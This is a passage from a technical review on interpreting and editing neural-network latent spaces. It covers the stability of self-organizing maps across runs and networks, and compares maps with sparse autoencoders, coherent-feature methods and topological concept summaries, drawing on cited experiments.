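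Shuffling alone would be too easy a test for the grid, because it would replace similar prototypes with random ones. The earlier experiment in which Irie and colleagues shifted code numbers had the same weakness. A further version of MUSIC should therefore preserve the same number of prototypes, chosen by latent distance. The possible results would have different explanations:

| Result | Likely source of the benefit |
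|---|---|
| K-means prototypes work as well as the SOM's | The preserved distances, with no need for a SOM |
| The SOM's prototypes work better, but shuffling their positions has no effect | Where SOM training places the prototypes |
| Shuffling makes the edits worse, but choosing by latent distance works as well as the original grid | Preserving nearby prototypes, with no need for a grid |
| The original grid works better than both alternatives | The order of the grid |

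Each of these comparisons needs paths that are equally far from the target. For the female cluster, researchers could compare the faces at mean distances of 20, 15, 10 and 5. They should also include a method that moves straight towards the same sequence of random cluster members as MUSIC but doesn't preserve distances. The difference between the two would measure the effect of preserving distances.

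*Steering dense music retrieval with open-vocabulary concept discovery* (2026) offers a model for reporting the results. It describes edits to the vectors that represent audio recordings, such as strengthening the concept "piano", and compares the methods at equal edit strengths. For 20 concepts, it also plots the size of the intended change against the damage to everything else. The curves show only the top tenth of results at each level of damage, so a similar study of MUSIC should also report typical results.

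Identity should be measured independently of the map. A face-recognition network that was not used to train the autoencoder or the SOM could compare each edited face with the starting face. The comparison should use the autoencoder's reconstruction of the starting face, so that reconstruction errors are not counted as effects of the edit.

Separate classifiers could check attributes such as gender, age, skin tone and lighting. This is particularly important for the edit towards darker-skinned faces, because the map groups faces by lighting as well as skin tone. If a face gets darker along the path, a change in lighting might be part of the reason.

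People should judge the edits too, because automatic classifiers can fail on blurred or distorted faces. Raters could see the starting face next to two edited versions, without knowing which method produced which, and choose the one that looks more like the same person. They could judge realism separately, since an edit can produce a sharp image but fail because it shows a different person. If people preferred one method in 60% of pairs, a study would need about 200 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the preference. Those comparisons should cover many starting faces, because 200 opinions about one face would be weak evidence of how the method works on others.

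## Would another training run give the same map?

Training a SOM usually involves chance. The prototypes often start at random positions, the inputs may arrive in random order, and the data are one sample of many possible ones. Two runs therefore rarely produce identical maps. Retraining the neural network as well can change the map even more, because the latent vectors change.

### Harmless and harmful differences

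Rotating a square grid by 90 degrees or reflecting it moves the cells but preserves the grid distances between them. A square map therefore has eight equivalent versions. A 32-by-32 torus has 8,192, because the map can also shift along its rows and columns. These differences affect only statements about absolute position, such as "smiling faces are in the top left".

Differences in neighbours are harmful. On the folded chain from earlier, the prototypes at (0, 0) and (0, 1) are five steps apart, but on the zigzag they are adjacent. If two runs ended in these two states, a user would look for similar inputs in different places depending on the run. One run may also split a group that another keeps together.

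### Counting how often two inputs are neighbours

In *Statistical tools to assess the reliability of self-organizing maps*, de Bodt, Cottrell and Verleysen train many maps and calculate the share in which two inputs land in the same cell or in adjacent cells. Rotations and reflections don't affect this share. Here is an invented example with five runs of a 10-by-10 map, where diagonal steps count as one:

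| Run | Input A (row, column) | Input B (row, column) | Steps apart | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 3) | (3, 4) | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | (9, 8) | (8, 7) | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | (2, 3) | (2, 9) | 6 | No |
| 4 | (5, 1) | (5, 1) | 0 | Yes |
| 5 | (4, 6) | (6, 6) | 2 | No |

Rotating the run 1 grid by 180 degrees would put both inputs where they are in run 2. Rotation doesn't change whether the inputs are neighbours, so both runs count the same way. The inputs are neighbours in three of the five runs, a share of 0.6.

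Some pairs will be neighbours by chance. A cell and its eight neighbours make up 9 of the 100 positions, so two randomly placed inputs are neighbours in about 9% of runs, or slightly fewer because cells at the edge have fewer neighbours. With U cells and L runs, a share is consistent with chance at the 5% level if it lies within

9/U ± 1.96 · √[(9/U)(1 − 9/U)/L].

For 100 cells and 40 runs, this range is 0.09 ± 0.089. Two inputs therefore attract each other if they are neighbours in at least 8 of the 40 runs, and repel each other if they are never neighbours. Pairs that are neighbours in 1 to 7 runs could be so by chance, and Bourgeois, Cottrell and colleagues (2015) call them "fickle" in *How to improve robustness in Kohonen maps and visualization in Factorial Analysis*.

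The count treats a separation of two steps the same as one of nine. The combined error from earlier accounts for the number of grid steps, so it allows a finer comparison of two maps. For the point (0, 0.4), this error was 5.4 on the folded chain and 1.4 on the zigzag. The relative difference is (5.4 − 1.4)/(5.4 + 1.4) = 0.59, and averaging it over all inputs gives a dissimilarity that is 0 for a map and its mirror image. A researcher with 40 maps could then publish the one that differs least from the others, instead of the one that looks best.

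### How stable are real maps?

De Bodt, Cottrell and Verleysen tested 7-by-7 maps of 96 countries, each described by seven figures such as income per head and inflation. They trained 100 maps, each on a sample of 96 countries drawn with replacement, so some countries appeared more than once and others were missing. Any two countries appear together in only about 40% of such samples, which leaves about 40 comparisons per pair. The shares for four pairs were:

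| Pair | Same cell | Same or adjacent cell |
|---|---|---|
| Finland and Ireland | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Greece and Italy | 0 | 0.58 |
| Albania and Ivory Coast | 0 | 0.17 |
| Namibia and Uruguay | 0 | 0 |

On this map, two countries would fall in the same or adjacent cells by chance about 15% of the time, so it would be wrong to draw conclusions from a single map that showed Albania next to Ivory Coast. 82% of all pairs were neighbours significantly more or less often than chance, although many of these must be pairs that reliably stay apart.

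A 6-by-6 map of more than 4,000 abalone shells did much worse. The shares were close to those of a map with no order, so most neighbour relations were unreliable. The researchers attribute this to the lack of well-separated classes in the data. If they are right, latent spaces in which faces vary gradually could have the same problem.

These experiments kept the starting prototypes fixed because earlier simulations by the same researchers had suggested that the sample matters much more. But runs on identical data can also differ considerably. Bourgeois and colleagues mapped 219 words from eight medieval arithmetic manuscripts. *Raison* (reason) and *dire* (to say) were six steps apart on one map and adjacent on another. They were neighbours in only 2 of 40 runs, so the second map was misleading. *Double* and *doubler* (to double) were neighbours in 37.

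Instability can be informative. Bourgeois and colleagues looked for words with many fickle pairs and interpreted them as vocabulary that the manuscripts share and that doesn't belong to any one region. On a map of faces, an input whose neighbours change from run to run might similarly lie between groups, and a display could mark it as uncertain.

The largest set of measurements comes from Rahaman, Samuel and Neamtiu's *Quantifying Nondeterminism and Inconsistency in Self-organizing Map Implementations*. They trained 30 maps per data set with each of four software packages, using the same data and settings, and report that results varied significantly for at least 375 of 381 data sets. Their test compares the 30 scores with 30 copies of the average, which do not vary, so a significant result does not mean the variation was large.

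The ranges are more useful, though the published ones are the most extreme. With one package, topographic error ranged from 0.04 to 0.96 on one data set. With another, trustworthiness ranged from 0.02 to 0.85 on a different data set. Random neighbourhoods should score about 0.5 for trustworthiness, so the 0.02 may reflect ties or a software fault and not just a bad layout. The widest range for a third package was 0.66 to 0.99. These scores also miss some harmful differences, because two maps can have the same trustworthiness score and still give an input different neighbours.

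### Repeatable is not the same as right

A fixed starting point removes one source of variation. Ubukata and colleagues started all their maps from the data's principal components, the directions in which the data vary most, so that random starts could not affect the comparison.

*Initialization of Self-Organizing Maps* (2012) compares how well maps fit the data when they start from the principal components and when they start at random. For 50 prototypes on horseshoe-shaped data, the principal-component start left 1.32% of the variance unexplained, while random starts left 0.35% on average and 0.99% at worst. On a spiral, the principal-component start did better, leaving 0.13% against an average of 0.44% for random starts. A fixed start can therefore produce the same poor map every time, and the user never sees the alternatives.

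Grid size also affects stability. On the country data, the quantization error varied noticeably more between samples when the map grew from 7 by 7 to 8 by 8, so de Bodt, Cottrell and Verleysen chose the smaller map. With 64 cells for 96 countries, a few changes in the sample can easily move a prototype.

Neighbourhood width changes the result even without randomness, because a wider neighbourhood pulls adjacent prototypes closer. Ubukata and colleagues searched widths from 0.001 to 1,000 separately for each data set. A thorough stability test would therefore count neighbours across several reasonable widths and grid sizes as well as random seeds.

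### Two networks, two nearest prototypes

All of these tests take the latent vectors as given. But as the earlier example of lighting and smiling showed, a network can stretch one latent coordinate and still produce the same images. This can also change an input's nearest prototype. Here, the second network doubles the second coordinate after encoding and halves it again before decoding:

| | First network | Second network |
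|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Prototype P | (4, 1), distance 3 | (4, 2), distance 3 |
| Prototype Q | (1, 3), distance 2 | (1, 6), distance 4 |
| Best-matching unit | Q | P |

Reconstruction error is no reason to prefer either version. A SOM trained from scratch on the second network would also use more of its grid for the second coordinate.

Whitening, which Londei and colleagues applied to their face vectors, sets the scale by convention, giving every direction the same variance. Two latent spaces that differ only by stretching and rotation then have the same distances, so the two networks in the table would have the same winner.

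Giving every direction equal variance is still a choice. A direction in which faces barely differ may be mostly noise, yet it gets as much weight as one in which they differ greatly. Equalizing also makes distances depend on which photographs are in the collection. Adding many pictures taken in dim rooms increases the variance in lighting, so whitening shrinks the lighting differences between all the other faces.

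Whitening cannot undo nonlinear changes. Suppose the latent vectors form a round Gaussian cloud in the plane, and a second encoder rotates each point around the centre by an angle that grows smoothly with its distance from the centre, from 0 degrees at distance 1 to 180 degrees at distance 2. The cloud keeps the same distribution, and the decoder can reverse the rotation. But the point (2, 0) moves to (−2, 0) while (1, 0) stays where it was, so the distance between them grows from 1 to 3.

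Turning the points this way also mixes the two coordinates. This is a problem for disentanglement, which tries to find latent coordinates that each match one underlying factor, such as age or lighting. *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* (Barin-Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2019 result by Locatello and colleagues that disentanglement is impossible in the general nonlinear case without labels or further assumptions. A particular network may still separate age from lighting, but its good reconstructions are not evidence that it does. A SOM is built from the same latent vectors, so there is no better reason to treat its rows and columns as natural factors.

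### Measuring distance through the decoder

One remedy is to measure how much the decoder's output changes along the way from one latent vector to another. Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), in *Latent Space Oddity*, define the squared length of a very small step Δz as

Δzᵀ JᵀJ Δz,

where J is the matrix of the rates at which each output number changes with each latent coordinate. JᵀJ is the same kind of matrix as the g that gave the magnification factor of the generative topographic map. Adding up the lengths of the small steps gives the length of a path, and the length of the shortest path between two points is their geodesic distance.

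In the table above, the second decoder halves the second coordinate, so the distance of 4 to prototype Q counts as 2. Q is then the nearest prototype, as in the first network.

Real decoders are unreliable far from the training data, and a shortest path might cross such a region. Arvanitidis and colleagues therefore include the decoder's uncertainty in the distance measure, which lengthens paths where uncertainty is high. The usual networks for estimating uncertainty extrapolate badly, so the paper uses one whose uncertainty grows with distance from a set of k-means centres. Even with this measure, path lengths depend on modelling choices, including a setting for how quickly the uncertainty grows.

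Arvanitidis and colleagues clustered handwritten digits with k-means, which uses no grid, once with each kind of distance. The better distance raised the F-measure, which combines precision and recall, from 78% to 94% for the digits 0, 1 and 2, from 78% to 90% for 3, 4 and 7, and from 65% to 81% for 5, 6 and 9.

A SOM could use the same geodesic distance to choose its winners, but this would take a lot of computation. Each distance requires its own optimisation, so comparing 10,000 inputs with 1,024 prototypes once would take about 10 million optimisations.

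### Which distances do the data determine?

Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, prove that geodesic distances are the same in any two trained models that give the data the same probability distribution, provided their decoders are smooth, cover the same surface and never send two latent vectors to the same output. Straight-line distances are guaranteed to match only if that surface is flat, meaning it could be laid out on a plane without stretching.

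They tested this by training 30 models from different random seeds and measuring the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. For every pair, they divided the standard deviation of the distance across models by its mean. On average, geodesic distances varied less than straight-line distances for both digits and photographs of faces. However, the face model did not guarantee the one-to-one decoder that the proof requires. Part of the variation in straight-line distances could arise because some latent spaces are larger overall, which would not change any best-matching unit.

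There is also evidence that the problem is smaller in practice than in theory. *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) reports surprisingly little curvature in variational autoencoders trained on faces and house numbers, so straight lines were close to the shortest paths. In the face experiment by Syrota and colleagues, images along the two kinds of path also looked almost the same.

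Even when the shortest path is straight, though, its latent length can be misleading. Both decoders in the two-prototype example could be linear, which would make every shortest path straight, but the nearest prototype would still differ between the two networks. For a SOM, how path lengths compare matters more than the shape of the paths.

Geodesic distances also require a way to compare outputs, usually by the difference between their pixels. Syrota and colleagues acknowledge that this choice directly affects the result, but argue that it is at least explicit. A change of lighting alters many more pixels than a smile does, so a map based on geodesic distances might group faces by lighting in every run. That map would be stable but no more useful to someone interested in expressions.

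### Which readings survive?

Some divisions in the data survive any smooth, reversible change to the latent space. Barin-Pacela and colleagues prove this for factors whose probability density jumps at fixed values, regardless of the other factors. If the grid formed by these jumps meets some further conditions, a model that aligns the jumps with its axes recovers the same cells, though the axes may be reordered or reversed.

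If a factor ranges from 0 to 4 and its density jumps at 0.5 and 2, a value of 1.5 lies in the middle cell. If another network squares the coordinate, the jumps move to 0.25 and 4 and the value moves to 2.25, which is still in the middle cell. With a SOM, squaring can move a value across a border. If the prototypes are at 1 and 3, the value 2.1 belongs to the second. After squaring, the prototypes are at 1 and 9 and the value is at 4.41, so it belongs to the first.

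The jumps are hard to find in practice. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) notes that estimates from a finite sample blur them into steep slopes, and that density estimates are unreliable in high dimensions. Its method therefore looks at only one or two factors at a time. The method beat the tested alternatives on every disentanglement benchmark, but it does not make an ordinary SOM's cells identifiable.

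Empty gaps also survive, because a smooth, reversible change cannot join two separate groups. But the width of a gap can change, and so can the height of the matching ridge in a U-matrix. In an example from Syrota and colleagues, two models trained separately on gene-activity data found similar clusters of cells but arranged them quite differently.

Readings of a map therefore differ in how far they can be trusted:

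| Reading | When it holds |
|---|---|
| "Smiling faces are in the top left" | On this map only |
| "These two faces are neighbours" | Across maps, if the pair stays together in repeated runs; across networks, only if it also does so after retraining |
| "These faces form a separate group" | Across equally good networks, if the gap is real |
| "This group lies between those two" | Only for the chosen distance, unless it recurs across retrained networks |
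| "The columns represent age" | Only where outside labels confirm it |

Edits are easier to check than these readings, because a user can decode the edited vector and look at the result. But the choice of scale affects the edit. In the earlier three-prototype example, MUSIC's step from (1, 0.5) pointed 9.5 degrees to the left of vertical. If the network had stored the first coordinate at twice the size, the same rule would have produced a step pointing only 2.4 degrees to the left when converted back to the original scale. A straight line to the target would be the same in both versions. Anyone comparing MUSIC with straight-line editing should therefore do so with and without whitening, and on more than one trained network.

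## Do other methods read and edit representations better?

Straight lines between latent vectors offer an alternative way to edit, but they do not help anyone read a representation. Several other methods do, and some also include a way to edit. They differ from prototype grids in what a person looks at and in what an edit changes:

| Method | What a person reads | What an edit changes | How researchers measure success |
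|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype grid | The cell an input falls in, and the inputs in nearby cells | Distances to chosen prototypes | Order of the map, quality of the decoded outputs |
| Sparse autoencoder | A short list of labelled features | The strength of one or more features | Reconstruction error, accuracy of the labels, changes in the network's output |
| Coherent features | The inputs that activate each feature most | No edits tested | Share of features that a judge finds interpretable |
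| Topological concept summary | How strongly the network represents each concept, and how far concepts depend on one another | The whole representation, through a learned transformation | Accuracy on a task after removing a concept |
| t-SNE and UMAP | Positions of inputs on a flat picture | No edit rule | Preserved neighbours, agreement with labels |

### Ten features or 1,024 cells

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that rewrites each latent vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Budd, Ideami and colleagues write it in *SplInterp* (2025) as

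z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

Here x is the latent vector, x̂ is its reconstruction and z is the code. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction in latent space. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping most entries of z at zero. A person or a language model labels a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. A user edits the representation by adding more or less of the feature's direction to x.

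Budd and colleagues show that SAEs generalise k-means. K-means encodes each input with one entry per cluster, exactly one of which is active. A trained SOM does the same when its output is only the best-matching unit. An SAE can have several active entries at once, so d features can divide the latent space into up to 2^d regions.

Suppose faces vary in ten independent yes-or-no attributes, such as smiling, glasses and beard. A map needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells to give each combination its own, which is the size of the face map of Londei and colleagues. An SAE needs only ten features. At Kohonen's guideline of 50 inputs per cell, the map would also need about 51,000 faces, whereas each of the ten features would be present in half the faces in any balanced collection.

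Editing is also harder on the map. To make a face smile without changing anything else, a user working with features changes one number, but a user of the map has to find the one cell, among 512 smiling ones, that matches the face in the other nine attributes. That cell is often not adjacent to the starting one. There are 5,120 pairs of combinations that differ in a single attribute, but a 32-by-32 grid has only 3,906 pairs of adjacent cells, even counting diagonals. At least 1,214 of the pairs must therefore sit in cells that aren't adjacent, however well training arranges the map.

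This example favours features because the attributes are independent and can occur together. Ten mutually exclusive categories need only ten cells, so a map has no disadvantage in that case.

Sharing features across the whole latent space sacrifices some accuracy. Budd and colleagues prove that the most accurate autoencoder made of flat pieces would give each region its own set of directions, so the first coordinate in one region would have no connection with the first coordinate in the next. An SAE uses the same directions everywhere, which allows a feature to keep its meaning across regions. On 100 points in three clusters, the SAE had lower error than k-means but higher error than k-means with a local direction added in each cell.

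### Concepts that vary continuously

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), found that the language model Llama-3.1-8B represents concepts with many possible values, such as years, temperatures and days of the week, along curves and curved surfaces, where nearby points have similar meanings. They then examined how five types of SAE, trained on 500 million tokens of text, represent these shapes.

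The ideal result, called capture, is a small, fixed group of features that together span the whole shape. In shattering, each feature covers its own piece of the shape, while in dilution, many redundant features overlap. The SAEs mostly showed dilution, needing far more features than a shape has dimensions. For calendar years, most SAEs had some features for the final digit, which were active every ten years, and others for the decade. No single feature shows that the network represents years in order, even though the reconstruction preserves that order.

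Curved shapes can also make it hard to edit with one feature. In a simplified example, the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Wednesday at (1, 0) and Thursday at (0.62, 0.78), and a feature points from the centre towards Thursday. Adding one unit of this feature to Wednesday gives (1.62, 0.78), which is only halfway round to Thursday and 1.8 times as far from the centre as any real day. Adding two units covers about two thirds of the angle but ends 2.7 times as far out. To reach Thursday, the user would also have to weaken a Wednesday feature. Moving in a straight line from Wednesday to Thursday avoids this problem because the line ends at Thursday and is never more than 10% of the radius inside the circle.

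Bhalla and colleagues made edits of this second kind in Llama. They averaged the latent vectors for each of two values, such as "Wednesday" and "Thursday", then moved smoothly between the averages. The model's next-word probabilities also changed smoothly. Each average is in effect a prototype, so this is good evidence that prototype edits can work in a language model. But the researchers computed the averages from labelled examples and did not use a grid.

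A ring of seven cells would map the weekdays very well, but a latent vector usually represents many concepts at once. A single map of the weekday, month and hour would need 7 × 12 × 24 = 2,016 cells to show every combination. Three separate maps would need only 43 cells in total, but they require a way to isolate the part of the latent vector that represents each concept.

Bhalla and colleagues partly solve this by grouping SAE features by whether they tend to be active together or to exclude one another. This produced clear groups for colours, days and temperature, but grouping features with similar directions did not. A SOM fitted to the feature directions would therefore probably scatter a concept's features across the grid. The researchers call their grouping a workaround because features that respond to several concepts blur the groups.

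SAEs may also share a weakness with SOMs, which give few cells to rare inputs. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) warns that an SAE can use many features to cover one common shape and fail to learn rarer concepts.

### Does a feature's label predict its effect?

Researchers often score labels automatically. A language model writes a label for a feature from examples, then predicts which new texts will activate the feature. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) measures interpretability by the share of correct predictions.

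Feature labels can still be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a feature that identifies Italian items almost perfectly but has the automatic label "names of researchers and scientific authors". A good score also doesn't prove that the network learned a concept in training. Budd and colleagues recount an experiment in which features from networks with random weights scored about as well as features from a trained one. Good reconstruction doesn't prove it either. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), SAEs explained about the same share of the variance in an untrained model as in the trained version.

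An accurate description of when a feature is active may not predict what happens when a user changes that feature. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested this in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026). Their "steering grid" is a table of experiments, not a grid of prototypes. The experiments vary the strength of an edit and compare edits to one feature with edits to several at once and edits in random directions.

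One feature in the language model Qwen3-1.7B was most active in replies such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", so its label was "AI self-disclaimer". The researchers added different amounts of its direction while the model answered questions about its identity:

| Strength of the edit | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

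Weakening the feature reduced disclaimers, as expected from its label, but strengthening it also reduced them. At +500, about a third of the average length of the latent vectors, the model began to talk like a contemplative philosopher. Most of these replies were repetitive, and only 12 of 96 passed the researchers' checks for varied wording.

The language model Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner result. At a strength of −200, the share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 97% to 61%, and the share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 6% to 100%. The text stayed as varied as before. The label predicted only the drop in disclaimers.

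It is not known how common such surprises are. A screen of 50 features in Qwen found no other convincing case, but it could easily have missed some because strong edits badly damaged the model's text. Another Qwen feature, labelled as being about humans creating art, behaved much as expected. Strengthening it raised the share of replies with philosophical vocabulary from 50% to 99%, and weakening it lowered the share to zero.

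Edits can also interact. Suppressing any one of three Qwen features at a strength of −500 left a recipe for tomato soup intact, but suppressing all three sometimes replaced the ingredients with meaningless codes. This happened in 7 of 72 replies across all prompts. The rate was 6 of 2,400 for random directions that disturbed the latent vectors equally, and none of 360 for five other sets of three features, so the size of the disturbance does not explain the damage in Qwen. But in Llama, one feature at matched strength did about as much damage as three, so part of the joint effect came from its size.

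A prototype's label also comes from the inputs that match it best, so map edits need the same tests. A user who moves a representation towards a prototype can stop on reaching it, whereas a feature's direction has no endpoint, so the user has to guess how far to go.

Some single edits work. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a neuron that is active for state capitals and was found without an SAE. In most of the examples, changing the neuron's strength switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas.

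Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues report in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) that the parts of a language model where a behaviour is most visible are not necessarily those where intervention works best. Similarly, a layer where d'Aquin's maps show a concept clearly could be a poor place to edit that concept.

### Features that cover neighbouring inputs

An SAE limits how many features are active but does not require the inputs that activate a feature to resemble one another. Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues add that requirement in *Learning Coherent Representations* (2026). They arrange the network's activations in a table with a row for each input and a column for each feature. Two inputs are close if they activate similar features, and two features are close if similar inputs activate them.

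Their training loss has two parts. The first, locality, penalises a feature whose inputs are far apart, and an input whose features are far apart. For feature j, the penalty is

Var(c_j) = Σᵢ vᵢ ‖r̄ − rᵢ‖²

where rᵢ is the row for input i, vᵢ is a weight that grows with the feature's activation on that input, and r̄ is the weighted average of the rows. If a feature responds equally to "mother" and "father", and their rows are 1 apart, each is 0.5 from the average and the penalty is 0.25. If it responds equally to "mother" and "1994", and these are 6 apart, the penalty is 9. A simple sparsity penalty would treat both features alike, because each responds to two words.

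The second part, covering, requires every input to have a feature that describes it well, and every feature to have an input that depends on it. If both penalties are small and a further condition on distances holds, the inputs and the features provably have similar overall shapes. Inputs on a circle should then have features that divide the circle into arcs. This resembles a SOM whose grid is shaped by the data instead of fixed as a rectangle.

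The researchers tested the coherence loss on the word vectors of a small language model with 2,000 words and 256 features. They gave each feature's ten most activating words to another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, which counted the feature as interpretable only if all ten shared a category. An average of 87.6 features passed over five runs. None passed in the baseline, which had non-negative activations but no coherence loss. The model trained with the loss predicted hidden words with 52.4% accuracy, slightly below the baseline's 53.3%.

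The strict rule makes the baseline look a little worse than it was. For example, it rejected a baseline feature whose ten words were eight place names, "moving" and "located". But Gaukstad and colleagues say a looser rule would accept nearly all the coherent features too. An independent measure, the overlap between a feature's top 20 words and a group of neighbouring words in an ordinary model, was 0.45 with the coherence loss and 0.22 without it.

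Some of the 87.6 features represent the same concept. In the first run, 11 of the 81 features that passed represented lists of numbers and 8 represented lists of years. Neighbouring cells on a map also often share a label. The baseline was not an SAE either, so the experiment does not show that coherence beats sparsity on language.

Like a jointly trained map, the method changes the representation it is meant to explain. Training could lower the loss by pushing the vocabulary into two distant groups, so the researchers also had to compare words within small neighbourhoods. On rotated images of the digits 3 and 7, some runs kept the digits on separate circles and others put both on one circle. Both solutions were coherent, but a user would interpret them quite differently.

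### Editing a summary of concepts

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) starts from concepts instead of cells or features. A user supplies a list of concepts or has a program discover them, and the method scores how strongly an existing network represents each one. The score, m, is how much better a simple predictor does when it uses the latent vectors than when it always makes the same guess.

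The method also measures how far concepts depend on one another. It erases concept i from the latent vectors and calculates how much of concept j's score disappears:

r(i→j) = 1 − m_j(after erasing i) / m_j

Suppose a network represents the type of bird in a photograph with a score of 0.6 and the background with a score of 0.5. If erasing the background lowers the bird score to 0.24, r is 0.6. If erasing the bird type lowers the background score to 0.3, r in the other direction is 0.4. Their average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the smaller original concept score, also 0.5, gives an interaction of 0.25.

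The concepts are like two mountain peaks, with heights of 0.6 and 0.5, joined by a pass at 0.25. With more concepts, the method records the height of each peak and of the pass where it joins a higher one. Topologists call this summary a persistence diagram. An edit sets new heights, for instance by lowering the pass to 0 while leaving both peaks unchanged. An optimiser then searches for a transformation of the latent vectors that produces the requested diagram.

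In their main test, Pont and Garth removed an unwanted concept from frozen image and text representations while trying to preserve performance on a classification task. They measured accuracy on the group of inputs where the classifier did worst, and compared methods only when a linear predictor could recover little of the removed concept. Separating the unwanted concept from the one being classified before erasing it improved seven existing erasure methods by an average of 21.9 percentage points. The gain was 54 points for bird photographs, 21 for biographies and about 6 for each of two other text collections.

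This is stronger evidence of useful editing than anything reported for prototype grids, because the outcome is accuracy on a separate task rather than a property of the edited path. But it doesn't show how much the topological summary contributes. Lowering the pairwise interactions directly, without building a diagram, would test that, much as using unordered prototypes would test how much the grid contributes.

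Pont and Garth prove that one version of their diagram stays the same under any reversible linear change of the coordinates, so this summary also avoids the problem of scale that affects SOMs. A diagram from one network can serve as the target for another network, even if the two have different numbers of latent dimensions.

However, the diagram gives no information about individual inputs. It can show that bird type and background are entangled, but not which photographs are unusual or what lies between two groups. It also leaves out any concept that is not on the list.

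### A fixed address for every input

A grid gives every input a row and a column, so people can refer to the same cell, count the inputs in it, or follow a patient across the map over time. Neither an SAE's list of features nor a concept diagram has such a layout.

*Latent Terrain* (2026), a paper on musical instruments built on audio autoencoders, reports that latent spaces can have more dimensions than a performer can control, so designers want controls with only a few. A flat map meets that need, even if it leaves much out.

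t-SNE and UMAP also produce flat pictures. They give each input its own position and try to keep similar inputs close together. *Artificial Neural Networks Jamming on the Beat* (2020) used t-SNE to display the latent space of a drum-pattern generator, and the clusters matched musical genres. In their basic form, these methods don't assign a latent vector to an empty spot in the picture, whereas every position on a SOM has a prototype that a decoder can use. But a user can still click on a displayed input and move towards its latent vector. A SOM has no edit rule of its own either.

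Wrong labels can also put features in the wrong place in a picture. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) uses HUMAP, a relative of UMAP, to arrange 36,864 SAE features by the wording of their automatic descriptions rather than by their directions in latent space. The Italian feature described above would therefore end up near academic topics.

Recent work with language models also uses SOMs as displays. *GENIUS* (2025) fits a 10-by-10 map to vectors that represent users' requests for physics simulations, to show which kinds of request the collection covers. *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (2026) maps neurons instead of inputs, grouping them by language, topic and type of context, but does not describe how the map was made.

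### The nearest thing to a direct comparison

A brief literature search found no study that compares a SOM with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the same latent vectors. The closest experiment is by Ranka, Pandere and D'souza, who combined a grid with SAEs in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026). They arranged an image classifier's neurons, rather than prototypes, on a grid and added a training penalty that pushes adjacent neurons toward similar weights.

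They then took the 16 neurons that a class activated most, copied their activations from an image of that class into another image, and measured the change in the classifier's output. Without the grid penalty, the change was 1.68 times as large as for 16 random neurons, and with a strong penalty it was 2.79 times as large. The penalty did not make individual neurons or SAE features significantly more selective for particular classes, and accuracy fell from 61.2% to 59.6%.

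The result suggests that a grid can concentrate a network's influence in fewer neurons, but not that people can find those neurons by looking at the grid. Ranka and colleagues chose the 16 neurons by their activation, not their position. These neurons were on average 9.9 grid steps apart, compared with 10.6 for random neurons, so they were scattered over most of the 16-by-24 sheet. The researchers leave a comparison with a SOM to future work.

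Researchers could compare a SOM and an SAE directly by fitting both to the same face vectors, labelled with ten attributes. They would use each method to change one attribute by the same amount and measure unwanted changes in the other nine. They should also leave some combinations out of the training data, such as smiling faces with both a beard and glasses. The SOM would have no cell for that combination, but the SAE could still produce it from three features it had learned separately.
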